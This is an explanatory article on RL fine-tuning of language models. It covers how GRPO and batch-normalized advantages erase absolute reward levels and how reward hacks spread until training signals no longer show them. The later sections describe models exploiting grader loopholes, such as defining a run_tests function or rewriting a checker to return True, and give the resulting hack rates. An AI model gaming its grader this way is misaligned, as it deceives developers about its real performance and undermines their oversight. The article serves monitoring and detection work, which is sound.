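# What relative and batch-normalized rewards hide from people monitoring RL fine-tuning

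## How RL fine-tuning turns rewards into relative scores

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a program or a second model scores them, and an optimizer changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually run RL after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, treats that order as the standard recipe. RL suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than demonstrating how to reach it, such as mathematics and programming.

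Most current methods compare each answer's score with the scores of other answers, either to the same prompt or across the same training step, and train on the difference. This makes training steadier, but it also removes the absolute level of the scores. If every answer gets worse by the same amount, or a flaw in the scorer inflates every score equally, the numbers used for training may not change.

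### One training step

The model under training is the policy, a term that treats the model as a rule for producing answers. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook of training runs and their failures, divides one training step into six stages:

1. The training software draws some prompts from a dataset, for instance mathematics problems or coding tasks.
2. For each prompt the policy generates several complete answers or attempts. Each of these is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. The software records the probability that the policy gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote. This is by far the slowest stage, because the policy writes one token at a time.
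3. A grader scores every rollout. It may be a program that runs unit tests or compares the final answer with a known solution, or it may be a model that predicts human preferences. Its score, before any further arithmetic, is the raw reward.
4. The software converts the raw rewards into advantages. An advantage is a relative score: its sign decides whether training encourages or discourages the rollout, and its size decides how strongly.
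5. The software runs the policy over the rollouts again and divides each token's current probability by the recorded one. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage to form the training objective. A clip removes any incentive to push the ratio further than about 20% in the direction the advantage favours.
6. The optimizer updates the weights, and the changed policy generates the next step's rollouts.

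A batch is all the rollouts from one step, across all its prompts. For example, the group-based comparison runs in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 16 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, for a batch of 128. In the simplest setting, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so when a correct solution contains one clumsy paragraph, training reinforces that paragraph along with the rest.

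### The grader's score and the quality people want

A raw reward is a measurement and can be wrong. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

A reward hack is a rollout that earns a high reward without doing the intended task. In an example from *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a shaped reward, which is a task reward with extra terms. The models earned one point for a correct answer and one point for using fewer than 200 tokens. One test question asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. A model trained on correctness alone reached the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. The model trained on the summed reward used eight tokens to write only "1" in the answer box. Both answers earn one point under the summed reward, but the guess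 is much easier to produce reliably.

The same paper uses a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022) that compares whole policies. In this definition, R is the grader's reward and R* is the true reward, meaning the quality people want. The pair is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average R while lowering the average R*. Nobody can compute R* during training, or it would serve as the reward. People approximate it with a stronger check, such as a full test suite or an expert's review, which is more reliable than the grader but takes more resources. The hack rate is the share of rollouts that such a check identifies as hacks.

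### Why training subtracts a baseline

A raw reward of 0.7 is hard to use by itself. As Verma notes, it may be an excellent result on a hard prompt or a poor one on an easy prompt. The software therefore subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the reward the policy usually earns, from the actual reward.

The mathematical case rests on a simple fact about probabilities. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, multiplies each rollout's reward r by ∇log π, the direction in weight space that makes that rollout more likely. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so these directions cancel out on average over the policy's own samples. Subtracting a constant b from every reward therefore leaves the average update where it was:

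average of (r − b) ∇log π = average of r ∇log π

Subtracting a baseline does reduce the noise around that average. Suppose the rewards for a prompt run from 0.6 to 0.9. Without a baseline, every rollout has a positive weight, so the update pushes up the probability of even the worst one. The worst rollout becomes less likely only when the sample also contains better ones that get a stronger push, and a small sample may not. With a baseline of 0.75, the worst rollout has a weight of −0.15 and the best +0.15, so the update depends less on which rollouts happen to be sampled. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, describe this as textbook variance reduction.

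Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method behind most early training on human feedback, gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's paper on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, notes that the critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it requires extra memory and computation. The paper also notes that a critic is hard to train to be accurate at every token, because the grader usually scores only the finished answer.

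DeepSeek's alternative was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers, or rollouts, from the policy for each prompt, 64 in the original run, and uses their average reward as the baseline. Because the rollouts share a prompt, this baseline adjusts for difficulty without a second network. The average includes the reward of the rollout being scored, so the baseline depends slightly on that rollout. This is harmless because, in a group of G rollouts, it only multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G, without changing its direction.

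### The GRPO advantage, worked through

GRPO subtracts the group mean and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. For rollout i with raw reward r_i, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (std + ε)

Subtracting the mean is centring. Centring and then dividing by the standard deviation is standardization.

Suppose a group of four rollouts has rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which have a mean of 0.75. The average squared difference from the mean is 0.0125, and its square root, the population standard deviation, is about 0.112.

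| Raw reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.15 | +1.34 |
| 0.8 | +0.05 | +0.45 |
| 0.7 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | −0.15 | −1.34 |

The update makes the first two rollouts more likely and the last two less likely, even though a reward of 0.7 might be good. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four. This gives 1.16 and 0.39 instead of 1.34 and 0.45, but the order and signs stay the same. If a pass-or-fail grader gives two passes and two failures, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each pass gets +1 and each failure gets −1.

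*DeepSeekMath*'s formula omits the small constant ε. Later papers such as *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) include it, and *AgentMath* (2025) describes its counterpart as a constant for numerical stability. Verma's code sets ε to one millionth, far too small to change the table. ε matters when all the rewards in a group are equal, because the standard deviation is then zero. Without ε the formula would divide zero by zero, and with it every advantage is zero. Such a zero-variance group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. With a pass-or-fail grader, it is either an all-pass group, in which the grader accepted every rollout, or an all-fail group, in which it accepted none.

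Some methods take the mean or the standard deviation over the whole batch instead of the group. REINFORCE++ uses a batch-level standard deviation, according to *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026). A batch-normalized reward is a reward standardized over the batch. This standardization rescales the grader's scores outside the policy, unlike the neural-network layer also called batch normalization, which rescales signals inside a network.

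### Why many methods also divide by the spread

Centring alone would give a usable advantage, but rewards vary more for some prompts than for others, and without the further division a few prompts can dominate the update.

If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward has variance p(1 − p). In Ge and colleagues' simplified model, the largest possible gradient from a prompt is proportional to that variance. The variance is 0.25 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and 0.09 for one that it solves a tenth of the time, so the first prompt's maximum gradient is 2.8 times the second's. Dividing by the standard deviation (0.5 and 0.3) reduces the ratio to about 1.7. The larger step this allows on the low-variance prompt is also safer than it looks, because in the model the limit on the objective's curvature falls with the variance too, and a flatter objective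 tolerates a longer step.

Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that AdamW, the usual optimizer, cancels out a factor common to all rewards. The proof assumes that the objective has no regularization penalty and that the optimizer's stability constant is negligible. Under those conditions, dividing each prompt's rewards by their spread would change almost nothing if every prompt had the same spread. When spreads differ, the division changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others.

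The case for subtracting a baseline is much stronger than the case for dividing by the spread of rewards, which has an uneven practical benefit. Ge and colleagues' proofs assume one correct answer per question and, in the main comparison, prompts whose gradients do not interfere with each other. In their experiments on two sets of mathematics problems, dividing by each prompt's own spread beat both no division and division by a global figure for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mostly in a middle phase of training when the spreads differed widely between prompts. At 7 billion parameters, they could not distinguish the schemes statistically.

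### Where group-based methods stand in 2026

Ge and colleagues call GRPO the de facto standard among RL algorithms for language-model reasoning. Training software also supports this. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, traced the code histories of seven open-source training frameworks up to October 2026. All seven include GSPO, a descendant of GRPO, and six include Dr. GRPO, which keeps the centring but drops the division. Six also offer dynamic sampling, which addresses groups that provide no training signal. These counts cover what the frameworks offer, which is not the same as what people use. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which scaled RL to a trillion parameters, chose among GRPO, DAPO, CISPO and GSPO. Fontana and colleagues treat all four as cases of one group-based formula.

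The main exception is long agentic work, where the model acts over many turns with tools. Rollouts there take very different times to finish, and a group has to wait for its slowest rollout while the policy keeps changing. Hou and colleagues went back to one rollout per prompt and a critic. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, their method brought a 30-billion-parameter model to 29.8%, against 27.0% for a stabilized GRPO. The Chinese developer Z.ai used the method in training its large model GLM-5.2. The DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* says instead that the team switched because it had cut long attempts into pieces, which made averaging over a group awkward. *Li²SAO* (2026) compared GRPO with a lighter version of the single-rollout method, without the specially pretrained critic, and found that GRPO did better on single-turn reasoning and worse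 on multi-turn agentic tasks.

Using a critic still leaves the absolute reward level out of the update. The advantage measures the reward relative to the critic's prediction, and if the critic tracks the policy, its predictions fall when rewards fall. Hou and colleagues update their critic twice for every policy update so that it tracks the policy.

Scoring answers relative to their group immediately removes the overall reward level. If all four rewards in the worked example fall by 0.5, to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the advantages stay the same. They sum to zero in both cases, which is one reason Fontana and colleagues advise against using the training loss to judge progress. The logs may still contain the raw rewards, or the software may never have saved them. Some graders only compare answers with each other, so they produce no level to save. A logged level may also be wrong because the policy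 fooled the grader.

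## What each kind of normalization removes

If every reward in a group rises or falls by the same amount, or grows or shrinks by the same factor, GRPO's advantages stay the same. The proof takes two lines. Replace each reward r with ar + b, where a is positive. The group mean becomes a·mean + b and the standard deviation becomes a·std, because adding b moves all the rewards together without spreading them. If ε is negligible, the new advantage is

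[(ar + b) − (a·mean + b)] / (a·std) = (r − mean) / std

which is the old advantage. *MO-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training with several rewards at once, contains the same proof. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on visual agents, extends it by letting every group have its own a and b. The rewards on one prompt can halve while those on another rise by 0.3, and no advantage in the batch changes.

If the rewards are multiplied by a and ε is kept in the denominator, the advantage becomes (r − mean) / (std + ε/a). Shrinking the rewards tenfold therefore has the same effect as making ε ten times larger, which matters only when the standard deviation is already tiny.

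### Three groups with the same advantages

The first group below is the worked example from the previous section.

| Raw rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.112 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.112 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 0.505 | 0.0112 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

The second group is the first with 0.4 subtracted (a = 1, b = −0.4). If the grader is accurate, every answer in it is much worse. The third group is the first multiplied by 0.1, plus 0.43. Its best and worst answers differ by only 0.03 but get the same advantages as answers 0.3 apart, which can turn grader noise into a strong training signal. The constant ε does little to prevent this. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets ε to 0.0001, a hundred times the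 value in Verma's code, and even that would lower the third group's advantages by less than 1%.

A pass-or-fail reward cannot fall from 0.9 to 0.5, so a drop in quality appears as fewer passes, which changes the advantages. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula. If a share ρ of the group gets the higher of two rewards, those rollouts have an advantage of √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and the others have −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)). With two passes out of eight, each pass gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58; with six passes, the values are +0.58 and −1.73. The advantages of a mixed group therefore preserve its pass rate but not the sizes of the two rewards.

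He et al. traced a failed training method to this loss. The method put a confidence target p in each prompt, and the model was supposed to answer only if its chance of being right exceeded p. A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −p/(1 − p), which is −1 at a target of 0.5 and −9 at a target of 0.9. Most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation erased the difference between those penalties. When the team reproduced the method, the model abstained about equally often at every target. They then dropped the division but kept the centring, and also rescaled the penalties during training. Averaged over eight benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way abstained about 19% of the time at a target of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Because they made both changes, the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping the division.

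### The schemes one by one

Dr. GRPO only subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the mean of the other rollouts instead. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the two results differ only by a constant factor. In the first group above, the best rollout is 0.15 above the mean of all four and 0.2 above the mean of the other three, and the ratio is 3/4 for every rollout. Both methods remove any shift that a whole group shares but preserve the spread of its rewards. Under Dr. GRPO, the third group's advantages are ±0.015 and ±0.005, a tenth of the first group's. But if the rewards on every prompt shrink by the same factor, AdamW largely cancels the change, under the conditions described earlier.

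GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, which removes their mean and spread. Only the order of the rewards and the relative sizes of the gaps between them remain.

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends standardizing over the batch for general training on human preferences, with a single rollout per prompt. This preserves differences in reward level between prompts. Suppose a batch consists of the first two groups in the table. The batch mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.229, so the first prompt's rollouts get advantages of +1.53, +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22, and the second prompt's get −0.22, −0.65, −1.09 and −1.53. The best answer to the second prompt now has a negative advantage, although that prompt may just be harder. If all eight rewards then fall by another 0.2, the advantages stay the same.

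PPO code also commonly standardizes over a batch, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) did in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, but it subtracts the critic's prediction first. A shift on one prompt then disappears once the critic learns to predict it. Many PPO programs compute the statistics over a minibatch, the slice of a batch used for one optimizer step. Small minibatches make these statistics noisy, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

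A popular hybrid subtracts the group mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Hu and colleagues use it for complex reasoning tasks, and *Magistral* (2025) reports that the French company Mistral used it for its first reasoning model. It removes every shift but keeps differences in spread between prompts. If a batch consists of the first and third groups, the best rollouts get +1.89 and +0.19, so the tenfold difference remains. Li, Jiang and colleagues measure this with squared advantages. A group's share of the batch's total is proportional to its share of the reward variance under batch scaling, while group scaling gives every group with any variance the same total.

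Running statistics, which are moving averages of the mean and standard deviation over past steps, remove the level with a delay. Suppose the software keeps 99% of the old mean at each step and adds 1% of the current step's mean. If rewards on all prompts suddenly fall by 0.4, the average centred reward is −0.4 at first, −0.2 after about 70 steps and close to zero after several hundred. A slow drift is harder to see. If rewards fall by 0.001 per step, the running mean trails by about 0.1, so the average centred reward settles near −0.1 however far rewards have fallen.

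The table lists which changes remain visible in the advantages.

| Scheme | Same shift on all prompts | Shift on one prompt | Slow drift on all prompts | Whole batch's spread changes | One prompt's spread changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring within a group (RLOO, Dr. GRPO) | Removed | Removed | Removed | Survives | Survives |
| Standardizing within a group (GRPO) | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
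| Standardizing over a batch (REINFORCE++, PPO code) | Removed | Survives, relative to other prompts | Removed | Removed | Survives |
| Group mean, then batch standard deviation | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | Survives |
| Running mean and standard deviation | Survives, then fades | Survives | Becomes a small constant offset | Survives, then fades | Survives |

### Why the average advantage says nothing about quality

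Standardizing advantages fixes their mean and spread. Deviations from a mean always sum to zero, so the average advantage is zero. The variance is the average squared deviation, so dividing each deviation by the standard deviation makes the average squared advantage one. With the sample standard deviation, the squares in a group of G rollouts add up to G − 1 instead of G, as Li, Jiang and colleagues note. A chart of the mean or spread therefore stays flat whether the policy improves or collapses.

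Group standardization gives the advantages in each group an average square of 1, unless all the rewards in the group are equal, in which case the advantages are all zero. If 40 of the 64 groups in a batch have mixed rewards, the average squared advantage over the batch is 40/64, or about 0.63. This average falls by the same amount whether a mixed group becomes all-pass or all-fail.

Not dividing by the standard deviation makes the spread informative, but only about how much the rollouts' rewards differ. When k of G rollouts pass, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(k(G − k))/G. Bay and Yearick proved that this number also sets the size of GRPO's update for the prompt. It is 0.433 whether two or six of eight rollouts pass, so a group that mostly fails can have the same spread as one that mostly passes.

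### Four cases of a missing level

Suppose the true quality of every answer falls by 0.4 and the advantages do not change. Detecting the drop then depends on what information is available besides the advantages.

- The level is absent from the gradient but present in the logs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained on batch-normalized advantages but also measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps. A fall would have shown up there.
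- The software computed the level but never logged it. If it saved each group's mean and standard deviation, an engineer can rebuild the rewards as mean + A × (std + ε). If it saved only the advantages, the invariance proof rules this out, because infinitely many sets of rewards would fit. The remaining option is to grade the saved rollouts again, if anyone saved them and the same grader still exists.
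- The level never existed, because the reward only compares answers. One method in *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) ranks the answers in each group and computes the reward from the rank alone. The best of several terrible answers earns as much as the best of several excellent ones, and better logging cannot change this.
- The level is in the logs but is wrong, because the policy fooled the grader. This happened in Verma's run, where the logged score held steady while accuracy fell. Only a stronger check reveals this.

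The fourth case is hard to diagnose from training curves. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues saw GRPO's reward and KL divergence (how far the policy has moved from its starting point) rise quickly, and took this as a sign that the policy was hacking the reward model. But GRPO then scored 46.8 on a chat benchmark, and their own method, whose divergence stayed much lower, scored 46.7, so the curves are consistent with hacking but do not establish it.

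### The case for discarding the level

Developers remove the reward level on purpose. Subtracting a constant from all rewards for a prompt doesn't change the average REINFORCE update, so if every raw reward fell by 0.4, the average update would stay the same even without normalization. Switching normalization off would therefore add noise without making training respond to the fall.

A batch mean is also a constant, so subtracting it gives the policy no extra push, on average, towards a higher absolute level of reward. This weakens Hu and colleagues' argument for batch normalization, which is that GRPO rewards an answer for beating other answers to the same prompt, not for being "globally good". The choice between a batch and a group mean affects how noisy the update is, and the choice of standard deviation affects how much weight each prompt gets. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training agents,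 gives a better argument for batch normalization, based on dividing by the standard deviation. Its proof that training converges holds for the batch's standard deviation, which is the same for every prompt, but not for the group's, which varies between prompts.

Normalization also makes training less sensitive to arbitrary choices of scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that very large advantages can make updates too aggressive and very small ones can make updates vanish. Group centring let Hu and colleagues use rewards of 0 and 1 or of −1 and 1 without redesigning anything else. *From Absolute to Relative* similarly defends pure ranking because reward models' absolute scores are often unstable.

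None of these reasons for keeping the level out of the update applies to logging it. Storing the raw reward takes one number per rollout. A run with 768 rollouts per step, the batch size in most of Khatri and colleagues' mathematics experiments, would produce 7.7 million rewards in 10,000 steps. At four bytes each, they would take about 31 megabytes, while the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 16 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format.

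### What controlled comparisons found

For pass-or-fail rewards, the choice of normalization has usually made little difference to the trained model. Khatri and colleagues found similar performance when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with division by the group's standard deviation, division by the batch's standard deviation, or no division. They chose the batch version because it was theoretically sound and marginally better, and concluded that normalization mainly affects how efficiently a run uses computing power rather than the best performance it can reach. Mistral's team made a similar comparison for *Magistral* and found no significant difference in benchmark results or in the growth of answer length.

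A calculation by Li, Jiang and colleagues helps to explain these results. When a group of eight pass-or-fail rewards includes both passes and failures, its sample standard deviation ranges from 0.354 (one pass or one failure) to 0.535 (an even split). Dividing by it can therefore change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51. For the groups of 16 that Khatri and colleagues used, the same formula gives a maximum of 2.07.

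Li, Jiang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of scaling by training models to recommend films, books and music in ten settings. With the standard reward, group scaling did better in six settings and batch scaling in four. The largest difference in recall was 1.2 percentage points, and most were under half a point.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, report larger differences. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. With rewards of 0 and 1, group standardization was more stable and ended higher than batch standardization, which often collapsed. When they changed the rewards to −1 and 1, batch standardization worked well again. This is strange because the change, r → 2r − 1, leaves standardized advantages unchanged, by the proof above. The difference must come from something outside the formula, such as chance variation between runs or another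 term in the training objective. They preferred the hybrid of group mean and batch standard deviation.

Hu and colleagues claim a clearer advantage for batch statistics. On math problems that required Python tools, their hybrid averaged 24.1%, compared with 22.6% for GRPO. They also changed the KL penalty, so normalization may not account for the whole gap.

The choice of whether to divide by a group's spread matters more when rewards are graded because, as Wei and colleagues point out, the spread can then differ between groups by orders of magnitude. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared GRPO's division with a fixed scaling factor on open-ended tasks. The fixed factor led to faster improvement and a higher peak, although this was a single diagnostic run. Wei and colleagues left the division out of their main comparisons on simulated control tasks,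 which also have graded rewards, because dividing can give too much weight to uninformative groups.

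## How a reward hack spreads until the advantages no longer show it

A new reward hack usually appears in a few rollouts, among honest attempts that fail. If the grader accepts it, GRPO gives it a large advantage because its reward is well above the group average. As the hack spreads, fewer rollouts fail and the average rises, so the hack's advantage shrinks. When every rollout in a group passes, all the advantages are zero, even if every rollout is a hack.

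### A hack's advantage in a group of 16

For pass-or-fail rewards, the formula from He and colleagues gives each pass an advantage that depends on the share of the group that passes. With k passes among K rollouts and the sample standard deviation, it becomes

A_pass = √((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk))

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) uses this formula to calculate how strongly GRPO reinforces an undetected hack. With the population standard deviation, every value for a group of 16 would be about 3% larger.

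| Passes among 16 rollouts | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Sum over all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.75 | −0.25 | 3.75 |
| 4 | +1.68 | −0.56 | 6.71 |
| 8 | +0.97 | −0.97 | 7.75 |
| 12 | +0.56 | −1.68 | 6.71 |
| 15 | +0.25 | −3.75 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 0 | no failures | 0 |

If all the passes are hacks, the advantage of each hack falls as hacks become more common, but the sum of their advantages rises until half the group is hacking. With 15 hacks in a group of 16, the update barely encourages each hack and strongly discourages the only other rollout, which gets an advantage of −3.75 even if it was an honest attempt that failed.

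The grader doesn't distinguish hacks from correct answers. If four hacks and four correct answers pass, all eight get an advantage of +0.97, the same as eight correct answers would. On a prompt that the policy can't solve without hacking, only the hacks get a positive advantage.

### How fast a hack spreads

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a growth equation from population genetics to predict which behaviours RL will make more common. If a share π of rollouts shows a behaviour, and those rollouts have mean advantage Ā, each batch adds κη·π·Ā to the behaviour's log-weight, which sets how likely the policy is to produce it. κη is a single constant for the whole training recipe.

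Under this formula, behaviours that are already common are reinforced faster. Suppose a hack appears in 20% of rollouts and an honest solution in 5%. Both pass and have the same advantage, but the hack's log-weight grows four times as fast.

For a behaviour competing with everything else, the report tracks the log-odds L = log(π/(1 − π)):

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

Here g is the difference between the behaviour's reward and that of the alternatives, measured in within-group standard deviations. If the hack always passes and everything else always fails, the rewards differ by 1 and the standard deviation is √(π(1 − π)), so the right-hand side becomes 2κη√(π(1 − π)). Solving this shows that √(π/(1 − π)) − √((1 − π)/π) grows by a constant amount per step. The hack therefore spreads slowly while it is rare, quickly in the middle, and slowly again as it nears universal use. If it takes 50 steps to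 spread from 10% to 90% of rollouts, it takes about 67 to go from 1% to 10%, another 67 from 90% to 99%, and about 200 from 99% to 99.9%.

The Beam team fitted the learning constant on one run, then used the checkpoint before RL to predict the reward gains of other training components and compared the predictions with the realized gains. The equation treats a behaviour as a single unit, ignoring differences between prompts. Under the equation, a hack that the policy never produces also cannot emerge, because growth is zero when π is zero. The report's companion formula for the reward, dR/dt = κησ_R, has a similar limit. Reward grows in proportion to the remaining within-group spread σ_R and levels off at the pass@k ceiling, the share of prompts on which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

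The product π·Ā is the total advantage of the rollouts that show the behaviour, divided by the number of all rollouts. Before training, Li, Wang and colleagues computed this quantity for hacks under various audit schemes. Its sign correctly predicted in 33 of 39 runs whether hacking would be suppressed. Its size was less useful, because a scheme that improved it on fixed samples did worse in real training.

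Trait Selection Decomposition addresses the same question for traits in general. It is a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced it in December 2026 in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* and tested it across several RL pipelines. The growth equation needs one selective advantage per behaviour, whereas the decomposition is meant to identify which pressures produce a change, so that developers can act on the cause.

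The framework predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Every environment could reinforce a habit of working out what the grader checks, but a trick for one test harness is reinforced only where that harness runs. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Physics of RL*, this advantage depends on updates to the habit in one environment transferring to others. The comment adds that some motivations may spread because they improve quickly with practice, even if they earn little reward at first.

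### How one strategy crowds out the others

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) studies competition between different ways of solving a problem. It groups rollouts by how training on one affects the others. Let U_i be the direction in weight space that makes rollout i more likely. Reinforcing rollout j with advantage A_j then changes the log-probability of rollout i by about ηA_j(U_i · U_j), where η is the learning rate. A strategy is a set of rollouts that reinforce each other and respond similarly to updates from rollouts outside the set. In a test on mathematics problems, these sets matched recognizably different solution methods.

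According to the paper's first theorem, GRPO, DAPO and GSPO eventually concentrate almost all the probability for a prompt on a single strategy, as long as accuracy stays above zero and below one. This happens with high probability after a burn-in that takes far fewer steps than the answers have tokens. Under the second theorem, the policy needs a minimum number of usable strategies to maintain a given accuracy. Together, the theorems imply that training narrows the policy until it can no longer sustain its accuracy. In experiments with two model families and five training recipes, accuracy improved for a time and then dropped abruptly.

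The theory assumes a tiny learning rate whose inverse is well above the answer's length in tokens and well below the cube of that length. A learning rate of one millionth and answers of 1,000 tokens satisfy this, since a million lies between a thousand and a billion. The theory also fixes the division into strategies at the start of training, so it doesn't cover a hack that the policy discovers later.

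The evidence for the second theorem is weaker than the evidence that collapse happens. Huang and colleagues checked the minimum on models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, and all of them satisfied it. But they deliberately assumed only four initial strategies per prompt, which makes the minimum lower and easier to satisfy. They also expect that an occasional run will not collapse, so a single stable run would not refute the theory.

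The strategies they studied are solution methods, not cheats, so the connection to hacking is an inference. If the surviving strategy is a hack, the training reward can stay high because the grader still accepts it. Huang and colleagues' warning index might help because it measures how similar the rollouts' gradients are and doesn't use their rewards. In their runs, the index crossed its alarm threshold before accuracy collapsed, but a high value could come from either a hack or a narrow honest method.

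### Hack rates in LeetCode and Countdown-Code

Researchers have measured how hacks spread in coding environments with deliberate loopholes. Wong and colleagues built one in 2026 from LeetCode programming problems. If the policy's answer includes a function called run_tests, the grader runs that function instead of the problem's own tests, so the policy can write a test that always passes. Researchers identify hacks by running the real test suite.

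*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa et al., 2026) builds the other main environment around an arithmetic puzzle. The policy must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it writes both a solution file and a test file. It can cheat by changing the target in the solution file to match its expression's result, or by rewriting the checking function to always return "True". The stronger check compares the expression with the original numbers and target.

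Li, Wang and colleagues trained small models from the Qwen family in both environments. Without audits, 24.2% of rollouts were hacks at step 80 in the LeetCode environment, and 25.4% at step 32 in Countdown-Code. They then continued training from those points for 40 more steps. In the LeetCode environment, even when they audited a random third of the passing rollouts, the runs ended with hack rates between 36% and 56%.

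Other experiments let hacking go further:

- *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports hack rates of 79.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 75.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model when nobody intervened. The smaller model solved only 11.5% of LeetCode problems, compared with 20.1% under the paper's best countermeasure.
- *hacktrace* (2026) compares the tests that the policy could see with the full set. In seven runs without a hacking penalty, the final policies passed the visible tests on 90% to 100% of problems but the full set on only 1.7%. An eighth run collapsed and passed neither.
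- Khalifa and colleagues described the loophole in the training prompt, and their models exploited it at rates near 100%. When they removed the description at test time, hacking almost disappeared. A clean result on ordinary prompts can therefore coexist with a saturated hack in training.

How quickly hacking takes hold also varies. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes runs of 400 steps in a coding environment and only 200 in a biography environment, partly because hacking began much earlier in the biography environment. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a policy trained only on Countdown-Code's flawed reward quickly learned to exploit it.

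These hack rates are not directly comparable because researchers define hacks differently. Li, Wang and colleagues count an answer only if it passes the weak check and fails the strong one. *SimHack* (2026), which uses two loopholes in LeetCode problems, also counts some working solutions if they show an intent to hack. Its reward gives 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 points for passing either the real tests or the loophole check, so an honest solution and a successful hack both receive 3.5.

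Because hacks and correct solutions receive the same reward, the advantages can fall to zero long before the hack rate reaches 100%. If 12 of 16 rollouts are hacks and the other four are correct, the hack rate is 75%, but the pass rate is 100% and every advantage is zero.

### What happens when every rollout passes

When all 16 responses in a group pass through the hack, their advantages are zero, so the reward neither reinforces the hack nor discourages it. The logged reward level is itself wrong in this case because it scores hacked answers as correct. Sixteen correct answers would produce the same rewards and advantages, so monitoring either one can't distinguish a saturated hack from mastery.

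The reward also doesn't push the policy back toward solving problems legitimately. If one rollout in a group of hacks solves the problem instead, it passes too, and all the advantages remain zero. If it attempts a real solution and fails, its advantage is −3.75 and each hack's is +0.25.

Many recipes also penalize KL divergence from the starting model, and Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, points out that this penalty does not vanish when the advantages are zero. If the hack was rare in the starting model, the penalty pulls the policy back towards less hacking. Some rollouts then fail again, so the advantages become nonzero and push the policy back towards the hack.

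Whether the penalty keeps a hack rare depends on the penalty's strength, β, and on the reward gap, Δ. In the simplest static model, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two behaviours by e^(Δ/β). Suppose a hack starts out in one of every 1,000 rollouts and earns one point more than an honest attempt. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the hack ends up in 96% of rollouts. With β = 1, the hack stays below 0.3%, but a correct solution with the same starting frequency and reward advantage would stay just as rare. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that if Δ/β is large enough, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on one strategy.

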